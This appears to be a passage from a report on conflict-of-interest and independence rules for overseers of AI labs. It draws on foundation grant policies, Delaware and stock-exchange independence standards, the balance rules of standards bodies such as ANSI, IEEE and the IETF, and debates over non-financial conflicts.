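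The Survival and Flourishing Fund has some other protections. It brings in new recommenders each year, so an applicant who loses out in one round will probably face different judges in the next. It also made $1,392,000 of its recommended grant to MIRI conditional on matching donations from others, which tests whether anyone outside the round wants to support the group.

### Whether connected people should decide

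The main argument for using grantmakers with ties to applicants is that they know things an application leaves out. Coefficient Giving says its staff's ties can give them useful context. An outsider might fund whoever writes the best application, but someone who has worked with an applicant may know that a celebrated project was mostly a colleague's work, or that an awkward proposal comes from an unusually good researcher.

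A simple calculation shows how much favouritism this knowledge could outweigh. Suppose that 50% of the money an outsider awards goes to successful projects. For a connected grantmaker, suppose the figure is 60% for money awarded on merit and 30% for money awarded to friends as a favour. The connected grantmaker does better as long as less than a third of their money goes to favours. These figures are invented, and a foundation would find it hard to measure any of them, particularly the share that goes to favours. The calculation also ignores promising newcomers who never apply because they assume the money goes to friends.

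Some funders accept these ties but disclose them. The *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* was a first draft of rules for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work among other causes. It would have let a fund member judge an application from a former partner if the relationship had ended more than a year earlier and the fund disclosed it when making the grant. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most such ties in 2017, so since then outsiders have had no record of them and no assurance that the person involved stepped aside.

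A small field can still have strong conflict of interest rules. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) relies on active scientists to judge one another's applications, and Swiss applicants have a constitutional right to an impartial procedure. The SNSF's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* acknowledges that independence is hard to reconcile with how interconnected research is, but says evaluators can still handle conflicts as the law requires. However, the SNSF covers many disciplines and may find replacement evaluators more easily than a funder of AI safety research.

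People with ties to an applicant can also share what they know without deciding who gets the money. An investigator could write down the relevant facts about a friend's project and answer questions, then leave the recommendation to someone else. The investigator's account might be slanted, so the new reviewer should check it with at least one person who has no tie to the applicant. That might take a few days, which is hard to justify for a $20,000 grant but reasonable for a $3 million one.

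## When a charitable tie costs a company director independence

A foundation's policy protects the charity's money, and the tax authorities enforce part of it. At a company, stockholders can sue, and in Delaware the outcome often depends on whether the directors who approved a decision were independent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies are both Delaware corporations. Anthropic must also meet Nasdaq's requirements because it closed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

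A Delaware court considers whether a director could judge a particular decision impartially, while a stock exchange considers whether the director is independent of the company in general. Ties to a charity can count against a director under either approach, but a tie that concerns a judge may not matter to the exchange.

### Oracle and the two Stanford professors

In January 2001, four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares for about $30 or more a share. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, raised over $894 million. On 1 March, Oracle announced that it had missed its earnings forecast, and the price fell as low as $15.75. Stockholders filed a derivative suit (a suit on the company's behalf) accusing the four of trading on inside information.

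A company can regain control of such a suit by handing it to a special litigation committee of independent directors. Oracle chose Hector Garcia-Molina, a computer scientist, and Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, who had both joined the board after the trades. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee wrote a 1,110-page report recommending that Oracle drop the case. A Delaware judge refused to let Oracle drop it (Strine, 2003, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*).

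Both committee members were tenured professors at Stanford University, and three of the four directors they had investigated had ties to Stanford. The committee disclosed only a few of these ties in its report. The rest emerged when the stockholders' lawyers obtained documents and testimony:

| Accused director | Ties to Stanford |
|---|---|
| Michael Boskin | Professor there; taught Grundfest in the 1970s and served with him on the steering committee of an economic policy institute |
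| Donald Lucas | Gave $4.1 million himself and chaired a family foundation that gave $11.7 million; chaired the same institute's advisory board; gave the law school $50,000 in stock after Grundfest made a speech at his request |
| Larry Ellison | His medical foundation paid or pledged nearly $10 million; he discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme |

The committee argued that none of this mattered because nobody could take away the professors' jobs, neither of them raised money for Stanford, and Lucas's gifts were tiny compared with the university's endowment. It also argued that directors lack independence only if an interested person dominates and controls them.

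Strine agreed that the professors' jobs were safe but rejected the domination test. He imagined two wealthy brothers on the same board. Neither controls the other, but no sensible person would let one investigate the other. On the endowment, he replied that endowments grow "one contribution at a time", so universities can't be indifferent to large donors, and that loyal professors know this.

Strine's concern was that someone in Grundfest's position could hardly judge Boskin, his old teacher, without thinking about their connections. Those thoughts could have made Grundfest more lenient than a stranger would have been, or even tougher. Strine did not find that the professors had favoured anyone.

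The outcome depended largely on the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence after the stockholders had seen the evidence. H2O's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a page from an online legal casebook, points out that the same ties might not have troubled a court at the start of the lawsuit. The committee's task was also unusually awkward, because accusing a colleague of a crime is harder than turning down a colleague's proposal. Courts seldom reject such a committee's request to end a case, according to Dallum (2009).

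The committee warned that a ruling against it would make it harder for companies to recruit academics as independent directors. Strine called this "overwrought". He reasoned that Stanford alone had 1,700 professors, so Oracle could have found suitable ones at other West Coast universities. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab only if enough qualified people have no ties to its founders and investors.

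### When stockholders have to supply the numbers

The decision in *In re J.P. Morgan Chase & Co. Shareholder Litigation* (2005) reached the opposite result. Stockholders claimed that the bank had overpaid for a rival, Bank One. One J.P. Morgan director was president of the American Museum of Natural History, which received donations from the bank. The court would not infer that she lacked independence, because the stockholders did not show how the donations would affect her judgment or what share of the museum's contributions came from the bank.

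*In re Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2011) concerned the investment bank's pay practices. Ruth Simmons, a Goldman director, was president of Brown University, which Goldman's charitable foundation had supported. Raising money was part of her job, so her tie was in one respect closer than those of the Oracle professors. But the stockholders again failed to show that the gifts were material to her, and the court did not treat them as a reason to doubt her independence.

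These two cases and Oracle can be set beside three earlier ones that Strine compares in a footnote:

| Case | Director's role at the charity | Gift | Who had to prove their point | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis v. Fuqua (1985) | University president | $10 million pledge from the chief executive, a trustee of the university | The committee | No |
| Disney (1998, partly reversed on appeal) | University president | Over $1 million from the chief executive | Stockholders | Yes |
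| The Limited (2002) | University president who had asked for the gift | $25 million from the chief executive | Stockholders | No |
| Oracle (2003) | Tenured professors | Millions from two accused directors and their foundations | The committee | No |
| J.P. Morgan (2005) | Museum president | Donations from the bank, with no share of the museum's income shown | Stockholders | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs (2011) | University president | Support from the bank's foundation, not shown to be material | Stockholders | Yes |

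The burden of proof does not explain every result. In The Limited, the stockholders had the burden of raising doubt about the university president's independence, and they met it. He had personally solicited a very large gift, and the court thought he might feel "owingness" towards the donor. A gift can therefore compromise a director even if no further money is expected. Strine conceded that Delaware judges had not been entirely consistent, and that his own decision was in tension with some others.

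Someone assessing a lab director's charitable tie should at least find out what share of the charity's income the donor provides and whether the director asked for the money. A director who runs a charity would have a good answer to a lawsuit if a founder supplied 2% of its budget through an open competition, but a much weaker one if the founder supplied 25% after a dinner with the director. Stockholders often can't tell these situations apart when they file suit, which is one reason for the lab to keep the figures in its own register.

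### Delaware's 2025 presumption

In March 2025, Delaware made it harder to challenge directors of listed companies. It amended section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling stockholders have an interest. The section now protects many of these transactions if informed, disinterested directors approve them. According to the bill's synopsis on Plural Policy, an approving committee needs at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested, and they must act in good faith and without gross negligence. The Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB21* still lets interested directors count towards a quorum, which the Charity Commission's guidance does not allow for conflicted trustees.

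The part most relevant to charitable ties is a presumption in section 144(d)(2). It applies when:

1. the company has stock listed on a national exchange;
2. the director is not a party to the transaction; and
3. the board has determined that the director meets the exchange's criteria for independence from the company and, where relevant, from its controlling stockholder.

This presumption is "heightened" under the law. Simpson Thacher (2025), the law firm that advised Oracle's committee, describes it as a burden of pleading and proof. To rebut the presumption, stockholders need "substantial and particularized facts" showing either that the director stands to gain or lose materially from the transaction, or that he or she has a "material relationship" with someone who does. Haynes Boone adds that a nomination or vote by an interested person is not enough by itself. Skadden's *New Day, New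 Rules* (2026) explains that before the change, courts alone decided whether a public company's director was disinterested.

Charitable ties can still rebut the presumption. The statute defines a material relationship as a family, financial, professional, employment or "other" relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. Strine's reasoning about loyalty to a university could apply to the "other" category. But stockholders would now have to prove that loyalty, whereas Oracle's committee had to disprove it.

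Today, the two Stanford professors would probably qualify for the presumption for a listed company's transactions. They were not executives of Stanford, and Oracle itself had given the university only a little over $300,000. It is less certain that the presumption would apply to a special litigation committee's decision to drop a lawsuit, because a court would first have to accept that such a decision is an "act or transaction" under the statute.

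The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, opposed the presumption. In a letter to Delaware's governor, quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), it argued that exchange standards generally rely on what directors volunteer in questionnaires, so boards can miss undisclosed conflicts. In Oracle, a committee with experienced lawyers left most of its members' Stanford ties out of a very long report, which supports the objection. The same 2025 legislation partly answers it by letting stockholders with a proper purpose inspect independence questionnaires, but this helps little if the questionnaires don't ask about donors.

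The protections also apply to some transactions from before the amendment, but not to lawsuits already pending by 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Stockholders challenged both the protections and their retroactive reach in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld both in early 2026, ruling that the legislature could change the rules. The court did not settle how large or close a charitable tie must be to overcome the presumption.

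A lab with no listed stock gets no such presumption, so a court would judge its directors by the older cases.

### What Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange count

The presumption depends on exchange criteria, so the exchanges' treatment of charities now matters in court too. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the director or a family member is an executive officer of an organisation that received more than 5% of its revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater, from the company. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) gives the period as the current fiscal year and the past three. Owning shares in the company does not automatically make a director dependent.

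The New York Stock Exchange is more lenient about gifts. It has a similar test for business payments, with a limit of $1 million or 2% of the other organisation's revenue, whichever is greater, but charitable contributions don't count towards it. If an independent director is an executive officer of a charity and the company's gifts to it exceeded the same limit in any of the past three years, the company must disclose them on its website or in its annual filings. The director can remain independent, but the board must consider the gifts when it judges independence, as Perkins Coie warns in its handbook.

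The effect depends on the charity's size:

| Charity's yearly revenue | Nasdaq: director loses independence above | New York: company must disclose above |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200,000 (10% of revenue) | $1 million (50%) |
| $20 million | $1 million (5%) | $1 million (5%) |
| $200 million | $10 million (5%) | $4 million (2%) |

The New York Stock Exchange's disclosure rule is poor at flagging ties to small charities. A company could supply almost half the revenue of a charity that takes in $2 million a year without having to disclose it under this rule. For a charity that takes in $200 million, the exchange requires disclosure of donations far smaller than those that would disqualify the director as independent under Nasdaq's rule.

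The timing of payments can also determine whether a director passes the test. Suppose the hypothetical trustee were a director of a Nasdaq-listed lab, and the lab itself, not a founder's foundation, gave her charity $3 million. If the charity had yearly revenue of $20 million, three annual payments of $1 million would each be 5% of revenue, exactly at the limit, and she would pass. A single payment of $3 million would be 15% of revenue, so she would fail that year and for the next three years. The charity gets the same amount either way, so a lab should look at the whole commitment as well as each year's payment.

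Nasdaq also excludes payments under non-discretionary matching programmes, in which the company matches any eligible gift an employee makes. This exception is sensible for small gifts, such as a $50 donation matched with another $50, but Anthropic's matching programme runs to billions of dollars. If that programme qualified for the exception, a director's charity could receive far more than 5% of its revenue through matched gifts without affecting the director's independence.

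Even if a director passes these tests, a Nasdaq board must also find that no other relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment. The New York exchange's proposed rules, which Strine quotes, advised boards to consider a relationship from the standpoint of both the director and any organisation the director is affiliated with. They listed charitable relationships among those that can be material. A careful board could therefore decide that a director who passes the numerical test is still too close to the company.

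### The exemption for controlled companies

Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from some of its independence requirements. A company qualifies if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. It does not need a majority of independent directors or wholly independent oversight of executive pay and board nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee, which supervises the company's accounts.

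Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company under these rules in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic can therefore use the exemption, but a company that qualifies can still choose to have a mostly independent board.

If a lab used the exemption, a director who failed the charity test could still help set executives' pay or choose board candidates. But the director would not get section 144's presumption, so stockholders could rely on the older cases to challenge that director's part in approving a deal. Ordinary decisions about products and safety seldom involve a deal with an insider, so neither the exemption nor the presumption would do much to protect those decisions from charitable ties.

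### Gifts and people the rules leave out

The exchange tests apply to directors, not to the trustees who elect them, even if the trust chooses most of the board. Nasdaq's test would not affect the hypothetical trustee's role even if her charity received 40% of its revenue from the lab. The directors she elected might each pass every test, and the lab could accurately report that a majority of its board was independent.

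The numerical tests also count only the company's money. Grants from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund should count, because Anthropic owns the fund outright and Nasdaq treats a company and its consolidated subsidiaries as one. The same grant from a founder's private foundation would not count, and neither would a gift from an investor, even one who made a fortune from the lab's shares.

In the Oracle case, Lucas, his family's foundation, Ellison's foundation and Oracle had together given or pledged Stanford about $26 million. Oracle's own gifts made up only about 1% of that, so a test limited to company payments would have missed almost all the money that led Strine to doubt the professors' independence.

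A lab could close both gaps by applying Nasdaq's 5% limit to its trustees as well as its directors, and by adding together gifts from the lab, its founders, its main investors and their foundations. Suppose a charity with $20 million in annual revenue receives $600,000 from the lab's fund, $500,000 from a founder's foundation and $400,000 from an investor in one year. Each gift is below the 5% limit of $1 million, but together they make up 7.5% of the charity's revenue. Because the three donors may not always want the same thing, a combined total above the limit would work better as a trigger for closer review than as an automatic ban.

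## How standards bodies balance interests instead of excluding them

Standards bodies expect their members to have a stake in the decisions they make, whereas federal agencies, foundations and stock exchanges mostly try to keep such people from deciding. A committee that writes safety requirements for boilers needs people who build, insure and operate them, and nearly all of these people stand to gain or lose from the result. The committee's rules therefore limit how much of the vote any one group can hold. Similar limits could suit AI oversight if experts without ties turn out to be scarce.

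### What ANSI requires

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop American National Standards. There were 235 of these organisations in late 2025, according to ANSI's training course *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2025). ANSI (2025) sets the minimum procedure they must follow, and ANSI (2026) required them to confirm that they comply with it.

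Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. A standards body can't reserve votes for its own members or charge fees that keep people out. It assigns each voter to an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, and must tell interested parties, on request, who the voters are and which category each is in. The category normally depends on the voter's employer or sponsor, and the training course advises classifying consultants by who pays for them to attend.

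Historically, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. Some developers write the stricter limit into their own procedures, as AARST (2026), which covers radon, does for all its standards committees. Here is how both limits would apply to a 12-seat committee on AI testing:

| AI labs | Organisations that use AI | General interest | Safety standard (at most 4 per category) | Other standard (at most 6) |
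|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Balanced | Balanced |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Too many labs | Balanced |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | Too many labs | Too many labs |

Removing two lab members from the second committee would not balance it for a safety standard, because the labs would still have four of the ten remaining seats. The committee could instead give two lab seats to other categories, or keep all six lab members and recruit six people from other categories. The first committee would lose its balance if one user resigned, because each of the other two categories would then have 4 of 11 seats, or 36%.

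Even with a limit on seats, the outcome of a vote also depends on turnout and abstentions. In an example rule from ANSI, a majority of the committee must return ballots, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. If all 12 members voted yes or no, four labs could not block a standard that the other eight supported, but they could if one of the eight abstained. The labs could also pass a standard with only their own four votes if just seven members returned ballots, with two voting against and one abstaining, because four of six is exactly two-thirds.

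A committee that exceeds the cap must try to recruit from the missing categories and document the effort, but ANSI does not automatically reject its standard. ANSI also does not define "safety-related". It assumes that a standard with "safety" in its title or scope qualifies, so a developer of AI standards might avoid the stricter limit for safety-related standards by writing about "reliability" instead.

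A separate rule forbids dominance, which means using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. A balanced committee can still have a dominant member, such as a chair who controls the agenda. Standards developers need to investigate dominance only if an interested party complains in writing. People harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI, but they have to prove the harm.

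### The letter that bypassed the committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most US states have adopted. It requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer rival, sold a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

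According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), John James was both a vice president of McDonnell & Miller and vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of the relevant part of its engineering code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

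ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who answered the question he had helped to write. He avoided having to show his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. In the reply, Hardin warned that a time delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level, but a device mounted high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code.

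Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. Two years later an internal investigation cleared everyone without discovering that James had worked on the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000.

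The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable too. The majority reasoned that the society's reputation had given the letter its force, and that only the society could take systematic steps to stop its officers from doing this again. Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He feared it would stop answering them, and that damages on this scale could destroy a nonprofit. By then, ASME had started publishing its answers, which let outsiders look for mistakes.

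A cap on each category's seats would not have stopped the letter, because nobody voted on it. The problem was the rule that let a chairman answer questions alone. Recusal would have worked better here, since Hardin should not have answered his own letter. A lab could have the same problem if its safety committee voted on releases but let the chair tell staff informally which tests were good enough.

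### The meeting full of new members

Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) was a dispute over a vote that followed the rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved steel tubing for electrical wires, and in 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, proposed adding its product. Plastic was more flexible and cheaper to install, but the concern that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis.

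One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. Almost anyone could join and attend. The appeals court's opinion, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, describes earlier trade association meetings at which steel producers agreed to bring as many voters as they could. Allied, the largest US maker of steel tubing, promised at least 100.

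According to the U.S. Supreme Court, steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships, registration and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included staff from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

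Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Allied's lawyer later relied on the same point at the U.S. Supreme Court, saying that the association openly allowed interested members to choose representatives and instruct them how to vote. The trial jury had agreed that Allied broke no rule and that it believed, at least in part, that plastic tubing was unsafe. But the jury still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

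The Supreme Court refused, by seven votes to two, to treat the vote-packing as protected lobbying. The majority held that obeying an association's rules is no defence if those rules fail to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the standard. Justice White dissented, arguing that the people who best understand a product are usually those who design, make and sell it, and that fear of lawsuits would drive them away. The majority answered that its ruling covered interested parties who take part in the decision, not those who only try to persuade an independent body.

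The steel companies could override the panel because the final decision was made at a meeting that didn't limit any one industry's votes. Openness, which ANSI requires, made it easier for them to pack that meeting. A balanced committee therefore offers little protection if a less balanced body can overrule it.

### Members who share a paymaster

The *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE SA, the standards arm of an international engineering association, address packing directly. If one party dominates a group, the bylaws normally combine the votes of everyone affiliated with that party into a single vote. Under this rule, Allied's 155 recruits would have had one vote between them.

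To balance interests, IEEE SA has to know whose interests each member may represent. It asks members for their employer and their affiliations, which include anyone who has paid or will pay, directly or indirectly, for them to take part. Members must disclose these affiliations even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. For consultants with several clients, IEEE SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation* suggests asking whether future work probably depends on taking a position the client likes.

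IEEE SA tightened its disclosure requirements after a dispute over a mobile broadband standard, 802.20. It suspended the working group in June 2006, and *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) cited repeated appeals, a lack of transparency and possible dominance. RCR Wireless' *20 working group officers dismissed after in-fighting about standard* reports that Intel had complained of voting improprieties and that its engineers accused consultants connected to Qualcomm of voting as a bloc. Qualcomm declined to comment. IEEE SA replaced the group's officers and, as TMCnet reports, clarified what members had to disclose. IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation* lists one member's employer as his own consulting firm and his affiliation as Huawei, which a list of employers alone would not have shown.

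### Individuals, patents and referees

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, doesn't assign people to interest categories. Participants speak as individuals, not for their employers, and working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. This makes it less useful to fill a meeting with supporters, but it gives more power to the chairs who judge whether there is consensus. Employers still pay many participants' salaries and travel costs, so speaking as individuals doesn't remove the interest.

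At the IETF, participants who know that they, their employer or their sponsor own a patent covering a proposal must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. Without this rule, a company could steer the group towards its own invention and then charge everyone who used the standard. ANSI only encourages participants to disclose such patents, but once ANSI knows of one, the standard's developer must seek a licensing assurance from the owner.

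The IETF's choice between disclosing an interest and not taking part would suit an overseer whose charity is discussing a confidential gift. The overseer could keep the donor's secret by staying out of any decision that affects the donor. Colleagues might guess the reason, but this is better than taking part without telling them about the possible gift.

Standards bodies also use recusal, mainly for the people who check the process. ANSI expects members of the committees that approve standards and hear appeals to be neutral and to follow conflict of interest procedures. In its training course, ANSI tells standards developers to recuse anyone with a conflict from reviewing a complaint of dominance. A lab could similarly let people with declared interests advise on a testing policy, and have people without those interests decide whether the advisors followed the rules.

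### Who writes AI standards

The most detailed recent figures on AI standards concern JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and companies that follow the harmonised standards can be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry has too much influence over AI standards. Of the 143 members it examined, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together making up 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group also counted 23 academics (16%) and 13 people from civil society (9%).

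A 55% share would exceed both of ANSI's historical limits if all these companies and consultancies formed one category. They might fall into different categories, though, because a bank that buys AI systems is a user and a consultant's category would depend on the client. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards, so the figures are better evidence of who drafts the text than of who approves it. Drafting still matters because most of the technical choices are in the text by the time anyone votes.

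Outsiders have trouble checking the figures. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the committee publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a principle of standards work and part of a code of conduct that every participant must respect. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who raised the matter with the Commission's president in the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. ANSI requires standards developers to reveal the names and categories of voting members on request, a rule that would settle much of this dispute.

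Consumer representatives made up less than 2% of participants in the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2023, according to ANSI. ISO develops AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, but the figure covers committees on every subject, so the share on AI committees could be higher or lower.

Cost is one obstacle, since companies can treat attendance as part of an employee's job while a small charity may have to find money for fees and travel. ANSI does not require standards developers to pay for consumers to attend, though some do. In 2022 ANSI set up a fund to help consumers take part, with money from five founding contributors, including the Toy Association, a trade group for toy companies. This is a sensible use of industry money, but a consumer advocate who depended on it might hesitate to criticise toy makers.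 Pooling the contributions reduces that risk, because no single contributor pays for a particular advocate. In Europe, a 2012 regulation allows the EU to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work.

People can also contribute without a committee seat. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from Europe's trade union confederation, explains that any interested party in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment on draft standards through a public enquiry. This costs less than attending meetings for years, but the enquiry comes late in the process and commenters get no vote.

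### Would balance work at an AI lab?

The boards of AI labs are probably too small for the cap of one-third of seats per interest category. A seven-seat board could give each category at most two seats, so it would need at least four categories. A five-seat board would need five, with one seat each. Company directors also owe loyalty to the company, so they can't simply vote for users or workers as a standards committee member might. The approach makes more sense for a larger advisory panel, or for a committee that writes testing requirements for several labs.

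The categories would also be hard to define. A university professor might consult for one lab and receive research grants from an investor in another. ANSI would normally classify the professor by the university's interests, unless someone else sponsored the professor's committee work. It could therefore put the professor in the general interest category, alongside people with no ties to any lab.

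Two members with different employers may also depend on the same funder. Suppose the balanced committee of 12 includes three researchers from nonprofits in the general interest category and two people from charitable hospitals that use AI, and that one foundation supplies at least 10% of each of their five employers' budgets. The committee still meets the cap, but 42% of its members work for organisations that share a main funder. ANSI counts someone as a sponsor only if the money is specifically for a person's participation, so a general grant to the employer would not change the member's category.

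Combining the five votes into one, as IEEE SA does with a dominant party, could make the balance worse, because the four labs would then hold half of the committee's eight votes. It would also prevent five people who may share only a donor from voting differently from each other.

A less strict rule would apply the one-third limit twice when choosing members, first to interest categories and then to employers' main funders. The committee in the example would need to replace only one of the five. If it couldn't find a suitable replacement, it could follow ANSI's practice for unbalanced committees and document which groups it had approached, so that outsiders could suggest people it had missed.

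## Whether shared beliefs and advocacy count as a conflict

A committee can meet every limit on its members' employers and funders and still be full of people who think alike. Suppose the hypothetical trustee believes labs should develop advanced AI much more slowly. Nobody pays her to believe this, and the lab may have chosen her partly for her caution. A colleague who wants to release a model could still object that she had made up her mind before she joined. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether beliefs like hers are conflicts of interest.

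### The case for leaving beliefs out

Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that beliefs, training and experience should not count as conflicts. Everyone has them, they argue, so a rule that treats them as conflicts makes conflicts look unavoidable and weakens the will to act on financial ones. It can also exclude people with a stake in the subject while others who claim to be neutral stay. The paper opens with a 2005 case in which a Scottish judge rejected a smoker's claim against Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the plaintiff's unpaid experts, who had dedicated their careers to their research, more biased than the company's highly paid ones.

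Bero and Grundy suggest three ways to tell a conflict from an ordinary interest. First, people could in theory get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, but they can't shed their scientific training. Second, a conflict biases judgment in a predictable direction. Industry funding biases it towards the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person, as when Coca-Cola's sponsorship steered a field of obesity research towards exercise and away from diet. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can also be conflicts, since people usually help their friends.

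The FDA's record supports their worry about exclusion. They cite an analysis of FDA recusals for "intellectual conflicts of interest", all of which led to decisions that favoured industry. Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, reports that the agency could not name any advisor it had recused for enthusiasm about a product. An AI lab could apply such a rule just as unevenly, by excluding an advisor who has warned about its models and keeping one who has praised them.

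### The case for counting them

Many institutions ask about beliefs. In a survey that Bero and Grundy cite, 57% of core clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, has a similar rule. Its code, quoted in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, covers clear opinions about the treatment under review, whether they come from a person's research or from a public statement that could seem prejudicial. It also covers holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest. Some guideline groups also bar authors from voting on recommendations that rest on their own studies.

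Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, defend asking about non-financial conflicts. They concede that there is less research on these conflicts, but argue that status, approval and conviction can influence people as strongly as money. In the Tuskegee study, for instance, researchers sacrificed the health of African-American men to learn what untreated syphilis does over time. Money and status also often come together, as when a drug company pays a doctor and promotes them as a leading expert.

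They also don't think that taking beliefs seriously means excluding people. A committee member whose illness might respond to a new drug could declare the illness, discuss it with colleagues or accept limits on voting. The example is awkward for Bero and Grundy because the member can't give up the illness but plainly has something to gain.

Rodwin prefers the law's definition of conflict of interest. In a published debate with Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (2018), he argues that stretching the term to cover opinions would make it another word for bias. Researchers reveal their opinions in their publications, where critics can answer them, but their finances often stay hidden. Public criticism is a weaker remedy at an AI lab, because a trustee's opinions may be public but outsiders can't correct her reading of a confidential safety report.

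The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Wiersma and colleagues don't want automatic exclusion either and share the concern about the FDA. Bero and Grundy would have members of a grant panel write short statements of their background and perspective, so that organisers could see which views were missing. The trustee could probably vote under either approach. A lab could ask for such statements when it sets up a large advisory panel, and appoint people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

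### Effective altruism and four kinds of tie

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence, and many of its members work on AI risk. Its donors, researchers and lab employees often know one another, so critics sometimes treat membership itself as a conflict of interest. This fails to distinguish between holding a view, belonging to a social network, taking pay from an organisation that campaigns for the view, and having lobbied on the decision at hand.

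Shared beliefs, funding and advocacy don't always occur together. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, describes Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard but said he was paying for his new AI policy group himself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from an organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded. The Center for AI Safety, also an Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

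Existing rules treat the four ties differently:

| Tie | Example for an overseer | Rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a view | She thinks labs should slow down | NICE's code, if she has expressed a clear opinion on the matter under review; the federal appearance rule protects political, religious and moral views |
| Belonging to a network | She attends the movement's conferences | None of the rules covers attendance; Coefficient Giving's policy covers close friends, and the federal rule can |
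| Taking pay from a campaigning organisation | She works for a group that wants limits on AI training | The medical journals' form; section 208, if the decision directly affects the group's finances |
| Having lobbied on the decision | She urged lawmakers to require the test she now has to assess | NICE's code, if she did so publicly; the federal rule, if she spoke for a group and its general provision applies |

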